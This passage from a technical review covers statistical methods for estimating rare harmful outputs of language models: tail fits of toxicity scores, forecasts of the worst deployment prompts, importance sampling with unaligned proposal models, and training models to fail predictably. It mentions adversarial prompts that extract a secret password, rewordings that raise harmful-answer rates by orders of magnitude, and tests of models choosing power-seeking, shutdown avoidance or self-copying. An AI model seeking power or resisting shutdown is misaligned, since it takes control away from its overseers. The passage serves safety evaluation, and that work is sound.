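A pair that passed all five gates then needed indices more than 0.10 apart, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. None of the six pairs qualified. The gates excluded three findings that a less careful analyst could have published.

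#### A difference that came from a small sample

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the input. The index rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

The pilot had only 100 excesses per condition. At indices around 0.83, the standard error of the difference is 1.83 × √(2/100), or 0.26, so the striking result was barely more than one standard error from zero. Zhou gives a formula for the number of excesses needed from each model:

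n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

Here Δ is the difference to detect, ξ is the typical index, and the constants are for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. For Δ = 0.10 and ξ = 0, the formula gives about 1,570 excesses. If 5% of scores exceed the threshold, that takes 1,570/0.05 = 31,400 prompts per model. The similarity to the normal curve's 31,574 is a coincidence. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 125,600 prompts, and detecting a difference of 0.10 with the threshold at the 99th percentile would take 157,000. A heavier tail also requires more prompts, 1.8 times as many at ξ = 1/3.

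Even 31,400 is too low under Zhou's stricter rule, which requires an estimated difference of at least 0.10. In simulations with a true difference of 0.10, about half the estimates fell below that minimum, so the difference passed only about 46% of the time. With a true difference of 0.15 and 1,500 excesses, it passed 90% of the time.

#### A heavy tail that came from the scoring scale

Detoxify scores can't exceed 1, but a positive index implies that they have no maximum. With all 30,000 prompts, the four models had indices of 0.91 to 1.21 at the 95th percentile, which would mean very heavy tails. Mistral-Nemo's 1.21 would even imply an infinite average excess. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the fit for three of the four models. At the 99th percentile, Mistral-Nemo's index fell to −1.01 because many of its scores were clustered just below 1.

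Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, the indices became −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179, and all four fits passed. The heavy tails had disappeared, although the completions were the same.

The tail index depends on the scale used to express the scores. Suppose the logits have an exponential tail with scale parameter β, and hence an index of 0. The odds, s/(1 − s) for a probability s, are e raised to the logit, so they have a power-law tail with an index of +β. The probabilities close to 1 have an index of −β. The same outputs, ranked in the same order, can therefore have a heavy, exponential or bounded tail, depending on whether they are expressed as odds, logits or probabilities. The average score in these runs was around 0.003, and probabilities that small are almost equal to the odds, which helps explain the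 large positive readings at the 95th percentile.

The corrected tails, which Zhou calls light, aren't necessarily normal. The normal curve's value near the 99th percentile, −0.13, lies inside all four 95% intervals, though only just for Qwen. Zero, the value for an exponential tail, lies inside two of them, including Qwen's. The data for those two models are therefore consistent with either a normal or an exponential tail. On the logit scale, an exponential tail would produce 4-sigma events 213 times as often as a normal one.

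Changing the scale also can't reveal differences in severity that the classifier didn't detect. Detoxify gave a fictional threat, a football fan's complaint and a quoted argument scores within 0.003 of each other. A human grader would have to judge whether one was much worse than another.

#### A difference that held at one threshold

Zhou next compared all six pairs on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, their intervals did not overlap, and the pair passed the first four gates. No pair did so at any other threshold. Qwen's index had a standard deviation of 0.17 across a wider scan of thresholds, so a difference of 0.139 at a single threshold means little. The fifth gate rejected the difference, which an evaluator who looked only at the 97th percentile would have had no reason to doubt.

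#### How far the result reaches

Zhou used one dataset, four fairly small models and two scorers. The second scorer measured how improbable each completion was according to another language model. Its scores have no upper limit, but the goodness-of-fit test still rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model. The highest-scoring completions were things like stray computer code and end-of-text markers, which were odd but not harmful. Zhou's gates can stop false findings, but no real comparison has yet passed all of them, so the only evidence that they accept true findings comes from simulations of the final criteria.

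The final comparison also had less data than the design required. Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing the problem with the scores, and 30,000 prompts give only 300 excesses there, fewer than the 500 the third gate requires. The fifth gate can't be fully applied at that threshold either, because it requires a comparison with the 101st percentile, which doesn't exist. With 300 excesses per model, Zhou's formula gives 80% power only for differences in tail index of about 0.22 or more, and the one pair of models that matched on both averages differed by 0.095. The study therefore gives good reasons to distrust a reported tail index, but it is weak evidence that models have the same one. Toxicity scores for ordinary completions may also be a poor guide to severe misuse.

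### Evidence of heavier tails on other scales

Wang (2026) reports in *ERRORQUAKE* that severity tails differ between models. Wang had language models grade 21 open-weight models' answers to 10,000 questions for factual error, in half-point steps from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. For 17 of the 21 models, a curve other than an exponential fit best, and Wang describes these tails as heavy, meaning that they fall more slowly than an exponential.

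The count is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of the winning curves were stretched exponentials, which can fall faster or more slowly than an exponential, depending on their exponent. With an exponent of 2, the tail is essentially normal. Wang also accepts that a scale with a maximum and eight non-zero levels can't support claims about a tail's ultimate shape. The choice of threshold also mattered here, since larger models appeared to have heavier tails when each model had its own threshold and lighter ones when every error counted. Merging the nine levels into five produced a ranking of models almost unrelated to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.16. Curves fitted to errors on easy questions also predicted too few severe errors on hard ones for 17 of the 21 models.

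Response length gives a much clearer case because it needs no grader. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models produce very long responses, using artificial prompts and no fitted curve. For OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the median response was 66 tokens (words or pieces of words). About 10% of responses reached 479 tokens, 1% reached 992, and 0.4% reached 20,000, where the test cut them off. An exponential tail drawn through the 10% and 1% points would put the chance of reaching 20,000 tokens at about 10⁻³⁹. The measured rate was about 1 in 260, because some prompts send the model into a loop. Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities apply to their artificial prompts, not to real use.

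Such a result does not necessarily mean that the scores have a heavy tail in the technical sense. *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* (2018) simulated 500 points from a mixture of two uniform distributions, both with hard limits, and at least six lay beyond 5 sigma. A model that usually behaves well and occasionally does something quite different will produce scores like these. A normal curve badly understates its worst outputs, and a tail index describes a smooth decline that the scores don't have. The useful response for an evaluator is to find out what the extreme outputs have in common.

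An evaluator who can't get a stable tail index can still describe the tail by averaging the harm among the worst 5% of prompts. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms, reports this average, which requires neither a generalized Pareto fit nor an assumption about the tail's shape. When *SHARP* expressed the result as a probability of any harm, most models scored above 0.96 and several were close to 0.99, which made them hard to tell apart. Its main statistic therefore adds up risks on a logarithmic scale.

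## Forecasting the worst deployment prompts from a small sample

An evaluator needs some severe outputs to fit a tail to severity scores, but most red-team samples contain few or none. The evaluator can instead measure how likely each prompt was to produce harm, rather than how bad its one output was.

A pass-or-fail test treats two refused prompts alike, even if one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting a harmful output and the other has a 1 in 10 billion chance. An evaluator who measures this elicitation probability for every prompt can learn from a sample with no harmful outputs, because the highest probabilities show how close the model came to failing and how quickly riskier prompts become rarer. Jones and colleagues use that pattern to forecast how risky the worst prompts will be in deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation.

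They measured elicitation probabilities in three ways. The first uses the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token. Anyone with access to these can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer in a single pass, without the model writing it. This takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words. The second calculates the probability of a telling keyword within that answer. It takes equally little compute and gives higher values, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. The third, drawing many outputs per prompt and counting the harmful ones, is closest to real use but takes the most compute. At 100 outputs per prompt, 1,000 prompts require 100,000 outputs, more than the 94,600 failure-free trials needed to bound the failure rate at the one-sided 4-sigma level. Some estimation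 methods need less compute, such as those in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

### The Gumbel-tail method

The method takes its name from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random draws. It has four steps:

1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into the score −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
2. Rank the scores and keep the ten highest.
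3. For each of the ten, estimate the share of all prompts that would score at least as high. For the i-th highest of m scores, a standard estimate is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares against the scores. Extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of deployment prompts, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The double logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near zero. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53 and 50% has a score of 0.37. However high the score rises, the probability stays below 1, so the line can't produce an impossible forecast.

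A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail. This method fixes the tail index at zero, whereas a generalized Pareto fit would estimate it from the data. Extreme value theory makes zero a reasonable guess for many distributions. Jones and colleagues also offer an analogy with the scaling laws of model training, but only as intuition, and the real support for the method is how accurate its forecasts are.

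For an invented example, suppose an evaluator measures 1,000 prompts and finds these ten highest elicitation probabilities:

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score | Log of estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | −2.14 | −6.22 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | −2.20 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 1 in 15,000 | −2.26 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 1 in 30,000 | −2.33 | −5.30 |
| 6 | 1 in 50,000 | −2.38 | −5.12 |
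| 7 | 1 in 70,000 | −2.41 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 1 in 120,000 | −2.46 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 1 in 150,000 | −2.48 | −4.71 |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 | −2.50 | −4.61 |

If the evaluator drew one output from each of the 1,000 prompts, all of them would be safe more than 99% of the time. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten points gives

log(share) = −4.08 × score − 14.82.

For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the share is 1/100,000 and its logarithm is −11.51. The score is (11.51 − 14.82)/4.08 = −0.81, so the forecast elicitation probability for the worst prompt is e^(−e^0.81), or 10.6%. That is roughly 100 times the probability for the worst prompt in the sample. For 10,000 prompts, the same line gives 1.9%.

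The line also gives an estimate of the harm rate, which is the elicitation probability averaged over all prompts. The estimate is about 1 in 100,000, and about 90% of it comes from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, which a sample of this size barely includes. With one output for each of 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one harmful output would be about 60%.

This estimate is well below the one-sided 4-sigma rate of 1 in 31,574, although 1,000 clean pass-or-fail trials can only bound the harm rate at 1 in 334. The forecast can estimate lower rates partly because it uses measured probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts, and partly because it assumes that the line stays straight for another factor of 100. The ten measured points can't confirm that assumption, however carefully they are measured and analyzed.

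### The test of a normal tail

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a normal curve fitted to all the scores, using evaluation sets of up to 1,000 prompts and deployments of up to 90,000. The prompts asked for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological, and a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The forecasts covered two Claude models and the base models Anthropic trained them from.

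| Forecast | Normal curve | Gumbel-tail method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt: share of forecasts that were too low | 72% | 34% |
| Worst prompt: average log error | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold: average log error | 3.3 to 4.0 | 0.8 |
| At least one harmful output in deployment: average log error | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The log error is in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50 and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. Even the better method is therefore often far off. Its forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time (the match with the other 72% is a coincidence), and Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

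The Gumbel-tail method also improved more with additional data. Its error for the worst prompt fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude as the evaluation set grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, while the normal curve's fell by only 0.08. With 100 prompts, the ten highest scores are the top tenth of the sample, which is not a very extreme tail. With this smaller set, the normal curve did slightly better for a deployment of 10,000, with an error of 2.10 against 2.15.

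#### Why frequency errors are so much larger

The third row of the table covers prompts that routinely elicit the behaviour, with an elicitation probability above a threshold between 10% and 90%. For these prompts, the normal curve was wrong by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 11,000, and the line was wrong by a factor of 6 or 7.

Suppose the 1,000 scores in the invented example have a mean of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A normal curve with these values matches the tenth-highest score almost exactly. But for the one-in-100,000 prompt, it predicts a score of −1.67, which is an elicitation probability of 0.5%. The line's prediction of 10.6% is 21 times as high.

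The two curves also give different estimates of how many prompts have an elicitation probability above 10%. The line gives 1 in 91,000. Under the normal curve, that threshold lies 6.2 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1 in 3.5 billion. The disagreement has grown from a factor of 21 to a factor of about 39,000, though the curves haven't changed. A normal curve falls so steeply this far from the mean that a modest shift in the score at a given rarity greatly changes how rare any particular score is estimated to be.

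The normal curve's frequency error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when fewer than 1 in m evaluation prompts passed the threshold, so the forecasts from larger sets were for rarer events.

#### Tests on other behaviours

The first two rows of the table use the probability of one fixed answer, which isn't quite what an evaluator cares about. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The Gumbel-tail method's average log error for the worst prompt was only 0.17, but the probabilities in this experiment were higher, which leaves less room for large log errors. The normal curve was unusable here because many prompts produced no harmful output in the sample, and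 an estimated probability of zero has a score of minus infinity.

They also tested multiple-choice questions on which a model could choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. On individual questions, the normal curve's forecasts for the worst system prompt were too low about 90% of the time, compared with 24% for the Gumbel-tail method. On groups of ten questions, the figures were 80% and 22%. But the normal curve had the smaller average absolute error on those groups, 0.056 compared with 0.073, so an evaluator who looked only at that average would choose the method that usually understates the risk.

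### Under-prediction on real user prompts

The prompts in these experiments came from a model following fixed instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' prompts that were labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The elicitation probability was the chance that a reply began with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They fitted the line to evaluation sets of 44 prompts and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random draws.

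For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This factor did not consistently rise or fall with model size. It was 55 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest.

Those factors are worse than an evaluator should usually expect, because each comes from the least favourable deployment size and a very small evaluation set. Opening with a swear word is also a mild harm. But the result shows that the 34% rate of low forecasts in the earlier tests doesn't carry over to other prompts.

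#### Rank noise

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into three parts. The first arises because the evaluator fits the line through ten points without knowing their true rarities, and it would remain even if the scores had a perfectly exponential tail. For example, the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but that prompt might be a 1-in-300 prompt or a 1-in-5,000 one.

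On average, this makes the forecast too high. The estimate i/(m + 1) understates how rare the top prompts typically are, so the line climbs too fast. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the evaluation set, the average forecast on an exponential tail equals the highest score expected from 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment contains. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that the method overestimated more often than it underestimated.

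An evaluator can correct this bias by reading the line as if the deployment were smaller. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a formula for this after the fact and do not use it in their experiments. In the invented example, the evaluator would treat the 100,000 prompts as about 31,000, and the forecast for the worst prompt would fall from 10.6% to 5.0%.

The correction removes the forecast's average error (its bias) but not its scatter. For 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts, bias accounts for only about a tenth of the mean squared error from rank noise. The paper also proves that no forecast that uses only the ten highest scores, and shifts and scales with them, could reduce this mean squared error by much more than half.

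#### Curvature of the tail

The second part depends on the model. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the true scores fall below the extended line and the forecast is too high, while a heavier tail makes the forecast too low. Normally distributed scores have a lighter-than-exponential tail, so the Gumbel-tail method would overestimate them, which is the safer error.

Real scores can curve away from the straight line used to forecast them in either direction. Schwarzer and Niekum used evaluation sets of 5,000 prompts to forecast deployments of 50,000, and found that the average forecast was too high for four of five natural scores, including reply length and toxicity. They suggest that some of these scores approach a ceiling and the line continues past it, but their checks were inconclusive.

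One of the five was the probability of an offensive first word, nearly the same quantity as in the test on eleven models. The deployment was always ten times the size of the evaluation set, and the average forecast was too low from 1,000 evaluation prompts but too high from 5,000 and 25,000. The under-prediction on toxic prompts may therefore be largely due to the small evaluation sets of 44. An evaluator also can't assume that the error will stay in the same direction as the sample grows.

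#### Kinds of prompt missing from the sample

The third part arises when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. If this kind makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that it is absent from m evaluation prompts but present among n deployment prompts is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

For 1,000 evaluation prompts and 100,000 deployment prompts, this gives:

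| How common the risky kind is | Absent from the evaluation | Absent from the evaluation but present in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 9.5% |

Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works 90% of the time. Nine times out of ten, the 1,000 evaluation prompts don't include the trick. The ten highest scores then match those in the invented example, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is still 10.6%. The true figure is at least 90%, because the deployment almost certainly includes the trick. The harm rate is about 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, so it is three times the one-sided 4-sigma rate instead of a third of it.

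A better forecasting formula would not help. A second model could be identical except that the trick doesn't work on it. Both models would get the same scores on all 1,000 evaluation prompts. Forecasts are calculated from those scores, so any formula would give both models the same forecast, which would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Using more than ten scores, choosing different rank estimates or fitting a generalized Pareto distribution can reduce the first two kinds of error, but none of these adds information about a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation. Adjusting forecasts by their average past error doesn't solve the problem either, because that average doesn't identify which models have the flaw.

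A larger sample helps, but slowly. Even a sample of 30,000 prompts has a 5% chance of containing no examples of a risky kind of prompt that occurs once in 10,000. A single example among the ten highest scores can change the line sharply, and Schwarzer and Niekum expect forecasts to vary widely in this range. The line describes the risky kind itself only when the sample contains many more than ten examples of it. That takes well over 100,000 prompts, which is more than the deployment the evaluator wanted to forecast.

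This problem arises even when evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same source. If they come from different sources, the forecast can fail for the same reason even when the sample is not unlucky. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that rare failures can become much more likely when the inputs change. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates for a given model varied substantially with the prompt distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of prompts from the same generator and did not study such changes, which may be part of why their forecasts did comparatively well.

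### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

Since a better formula can't fix the third kind of error, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment results from the evaluation results, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. In an early trial without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that works by raising a prompt's risk score. Because all prompts share the same model, a prompt's score can still rise as a side effect of other adjustments, so they also measure the risk afterwards.

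The main test is a game in which the model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts are adversarial ones optimized against the model, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment of 891 usually contains some. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, training cut the mean squared log error on new passwords from 3.08 to 0.070, so a typical error shrank from a factor of about 57 to a factor of about 1.8. The highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary safety training lowered that probability about as much but reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

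Other results are more mixed. In a simulated grid where an agent must avoid traps, forecast training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for training the agent only to perform well. Forecast training did better only after both were adjusted for average past error, with a factor of 52 compared with 26. In a harder version of the password game, forecast training improved the forecast at all four model sizes up to 8 billion parameters, but the factor ranged from 6 to 3,820 between runs.

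The first attempt on the toxic user prompts failed because the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly wrote asterisks. This improved the forecasts in all 12 runs and lowered the measured risk by dozens of orders of magnitude, but Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence. With a gentler version, which penalizes any large change to the scores, the 0.6-billion-parameter model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This version improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of toxic prompts and cut the overall squared error by a factor of 3.2.

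Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password a few words later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none. This is good evidence that the trained model does not commonly leak the password later in the reply. But by the rule of three, the upper bound on its leak rate is about 1 in 2,700 even if all the replies are independent, so the audit is far too small to confirm the tiny probabilities that the score implies.

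The method also needs examples of the rare prompts during training. The adversarial prompts in the password game were absent from most of the small evaluation sets, but the training data included them, and the new passwords were tested against the same kinds of attack. A developer who can collect a deployment-sized set of prompts once could use this training to make later, smaller evaluations more informative. The training does not protect against kinds of prompts the developer has never collected.

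## Estimating a rare harm rate with fewer samples

Forecasting how a model will respond to the worst deployment prompts requires an elicitation probability for each prompt tested. If a prompt's probability is at the one-sided 4-sigma rate, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% by counting harmful outputs would take about 3.2 million outputs.

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The evaluator samples from a source in which harm is common, then reweights the results to estimate the true rate. This works well for measuring the kinds of harm that the new source produces, but it doesn't make it easier to show that a harm is absent. The largest published reductions come from small models and artificial events.

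### How importance sampling works

Call the model being tested the target and the source of the samples the proposal. The proposal is often an altered copy of the target that gives harmful answers more readily. The method has four steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the proposal.
2. Have the grader mark each output as harmful or harmless.
3. Give each harmful output a weight, which is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless outputs count as zero.
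4. Add up the weights and divide by N.

The weights exactly cancel the oversampling. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of output x under the target and the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The expected result is

Σ q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) × h(x),

which is the target's harm rate. The proposal must be able to produce every harmful output that the target can produce, or the sum will leave some out.

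Suppose the target's harm rate is 1 in 31,574, the proposal's is 1 in 5, and the proposal makes every harmful output more likely by the same factor. That factor is 31,574/5, or about 6,315, so each harmful output has a weight of 1/6,315 = 0.000158. Among 1,000 outputs from the proposal, about 200 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.0317, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0000317, or 1 in 31,574.

The number of harmful outputs would vary by about 13 either way, so the standard error is 6.3% of the rate. Reaching the same precision by sampling from the target would take about 7.9 million outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the target would contain no harmful ones 97% of the time.

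### How a few large weights ruin an estimate

Real proposals don't amplify every harmful output equally. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the resulting error into two parts. If r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful, the squared standard error, relative to the squared harm rate, is

(1 − r)/(rN) + D/(rN).

Here D is the variance of the weights among harmful outputs, divided by the square of their mean. D was zero in the example because all the weights were equal. Making harm more common shrinks the first part, but it can enlarge the second if the proposal concentrates on a few kinds of harmful output.

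Suppose the target gives two kinds of harmful answer equally often, and the proposal rarely gives one of them:

| Kind of harmful answer | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the proposal | 1 in 63,148 | 1 in 5 | 0.000079 |
| Neglected by the proposal | 1 in 63,148 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.158 |

About 90% of runs of 1,000 outputs contain no neglected answers. In those runs, the estimate is about 1 in 63,000, half the true rate, and the evaluator would calculate a standard error of only 6%. Another 9% of runs contain exactly one, and its weight pushes the estimate up to about 1 in 5,700, 5.5 times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, but almost no single run gives an estimate close to it. The true standard error is 158% of the harm rate, because D is about 500.

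Long outputs make large weights more likely, because an output's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the target's probability for each of 50 tokens is 10% higher than the proposal's, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If each probability is 10% lower, the weight is about 0.005.

#### Effective sample size and its blind spot

The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size of the harmful outputs,

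(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size of 200 equally weighted outputs is 200. Adding one output that the sampling distribution rarely produces, and that therefore has a very large weight, lowers it to 1.2, which shows that the estimate depends almost entirely on that output.

But in the 90% of runs without a neglected answer, the effective sample size is still 200, the maximum for 200 harmful outputs. It depends only on the weights of outputs in the sample, so it can't detect a kind of failure that the proposal never produced. Yang and colleagues give the same warning, and they use effective sample size to adjust their proposal during training, but not as proof that the proposal covers every way the event can happen.

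Defensive sampling, a partial safeguard, draws a fixed share of the samples from the target itself. With a 10% share, no weight can exceed 10. That limit is loose for rare harms, since one harmful output with a weight of 10 among 1,000 outputs would add 0.01 to the estimate, or 316 times the one-sided 4-sigma rate. If the proposal never gave the neglected answer, that answer could appear only among the 100 or so outputs from the target, which would happen in about one in 630 runs.

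The safeguard makes a clean run interpretable because the mixture produces harm at least a tenth as often as the target. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 30/N on the target's harm rate, instead of 3/N. An evaluator would need about 946,000 clean outputs from the mixture to bound that rate at the one-sided 4-sigma level, ten times as many as from the target alone.

### Measuring harm on fixed prompts

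In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful requests. They first showed how much a single answer can miss by putting 313 undisguised harmful queries to five safety-trained models. For each query, each model gave one greedy answer, always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 answers with ordinary random sampling.

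| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with a harmful answer among 10,000 | False-positive rate that would produce the third column by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,890 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,420 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,810 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 31,600 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 50,700 |

With repeated sampling, the number of queries to which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer rose from about 5 to 232. It gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more once each query had over 1,000 answers.

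The last column, which is not from the paper, shows why the grader's accuracy matters. With 10,000 chances per query, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 7,420 harmless answers would produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74% even if every answer were safe. However, the same grader judged all five models. If its false-positive rate were the same for each, Olmo-3-7B's result would limit that rate to about 1 in 50,700, and false flags could explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points. The rate might differ between models, so the most reliable check would be for people to read the flagged answers.

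#### Ten to twenty times fewer samples

To estimate each query's elicitation probability, Angell and colleagues made altered versions of each model that were more likely to answer harmfully. They tried several settings on a tenth of the queries and chose the one whose outputs best matched the original model's harmful answers. Their estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the gains were larger where the behaviour was rarer.

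The comparison doesn't reach the 4-sigma rates. Its brute-force estimates came from 10,000 outputs, so the smallest one above zero was 1 in 10,000, and it excluded queries with an estimate of zero. A query at the one-sided 4-sigma rate would have a 73% chance of being excluded. If it were included, its brute-force estimate would be at least three times too high, and an accurate importance-sampling estimate would look too low. If the same saving held at that rate, an estimate with a 50% standard error would take roughly 6,300 to 12,600 outputs instead of 126,000.

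#### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 non-adversarial paraphrases of each of 309 queries. The estimated probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question, about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, a nearly identical wording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimate from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. That is a change from about 1/230 of the one-sided 4-sigma rate to 44 times that rate.

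The highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, so Angell and colleagues checked 100 of the queries by ordinary sampling. When they sampled 100 outputs for each from Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original queries produced a harmful answer, compared with 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimates. The high estimates therefore reflect a real effect.

The very low estimates deserve less trust. Phi-4's estimate for the same question was 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm. An estimate can be far too low because the proposal missed the target's most likely way of failing, as in the example with two kinds of answer.

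### Rarer events with known probabilities

To test importance sampling on much rarer events, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate. In the simplest test, a particular token (roughly, a word) had to appear somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. They added up the model's probability for that token at each position until it appeared, so each ordinary output contributed to the estimate even if the token never appeared. If the token has a 1-in-a-billion chance at each of ten positions, every output gives an estimate of about ten in a billion.

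Their proposal is a copy of the model, trained to make the event more likely while staying close to the original. They tested 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The table shows how many outputs it took on GPT-2 Small for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column includes the compute used to train the proposal, and a value below 1 means that importance sampling took more compute than brute force.

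| Event | Probability | Brute-force outputs | Importance-sampling outputs | Saving in outputs | Saving in computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words, in order | 1 in 9,700 | 29,000 | 256 | 113-fold | 0.42-fold |
| Three words, any order | 1 in 12,400 | 37,200 | 640 | 58-fold | 0.56-fold |
| Three words, in order | 1 in 33,100 | 99,200 | 256 | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Three words, in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
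| One word, average of ten events | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 84,000-fold | 949-fold |

The brute-force sample sizes follow the rule of three because an estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong, so 95% of runs must contain the event at least once.

For single-word events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the average saving in compute was more than 800-fold at every output length and level of accuracy that Yang and colleagues plotted. But the saving was only about 30% in the third row, where the probability almost equals the one-sided 4-sigma rate, because training the proposal used most of the compute that the smaller sample saved. At the two-sided rate, the results for similar events suggest that training could use more compute than it saves. An evaluator who wanted a more precise estimate would draw more outputs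 from the same trained proposal, so training would be a smaller share of the total compute.

Harmful behaviour is also harder to train toward than a single word, because the training needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. For a word, the model's own probability of producing it can serve as that signal. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest training toward a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command. A signal that covered some harmless outputs would only waste samples, but one that missed some routes to the harm would create the problem of neglected answers. The method also needed more outputs on the larger model, 1,445 compared with 349 for single-word events of similar rarity.

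### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

Angell and Yang and their colleagues hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces the event. The harm rate in deployment also depends on which prompts users send, and the effect of rewording suggests that the choice of test prompts can greatly change the estimate.

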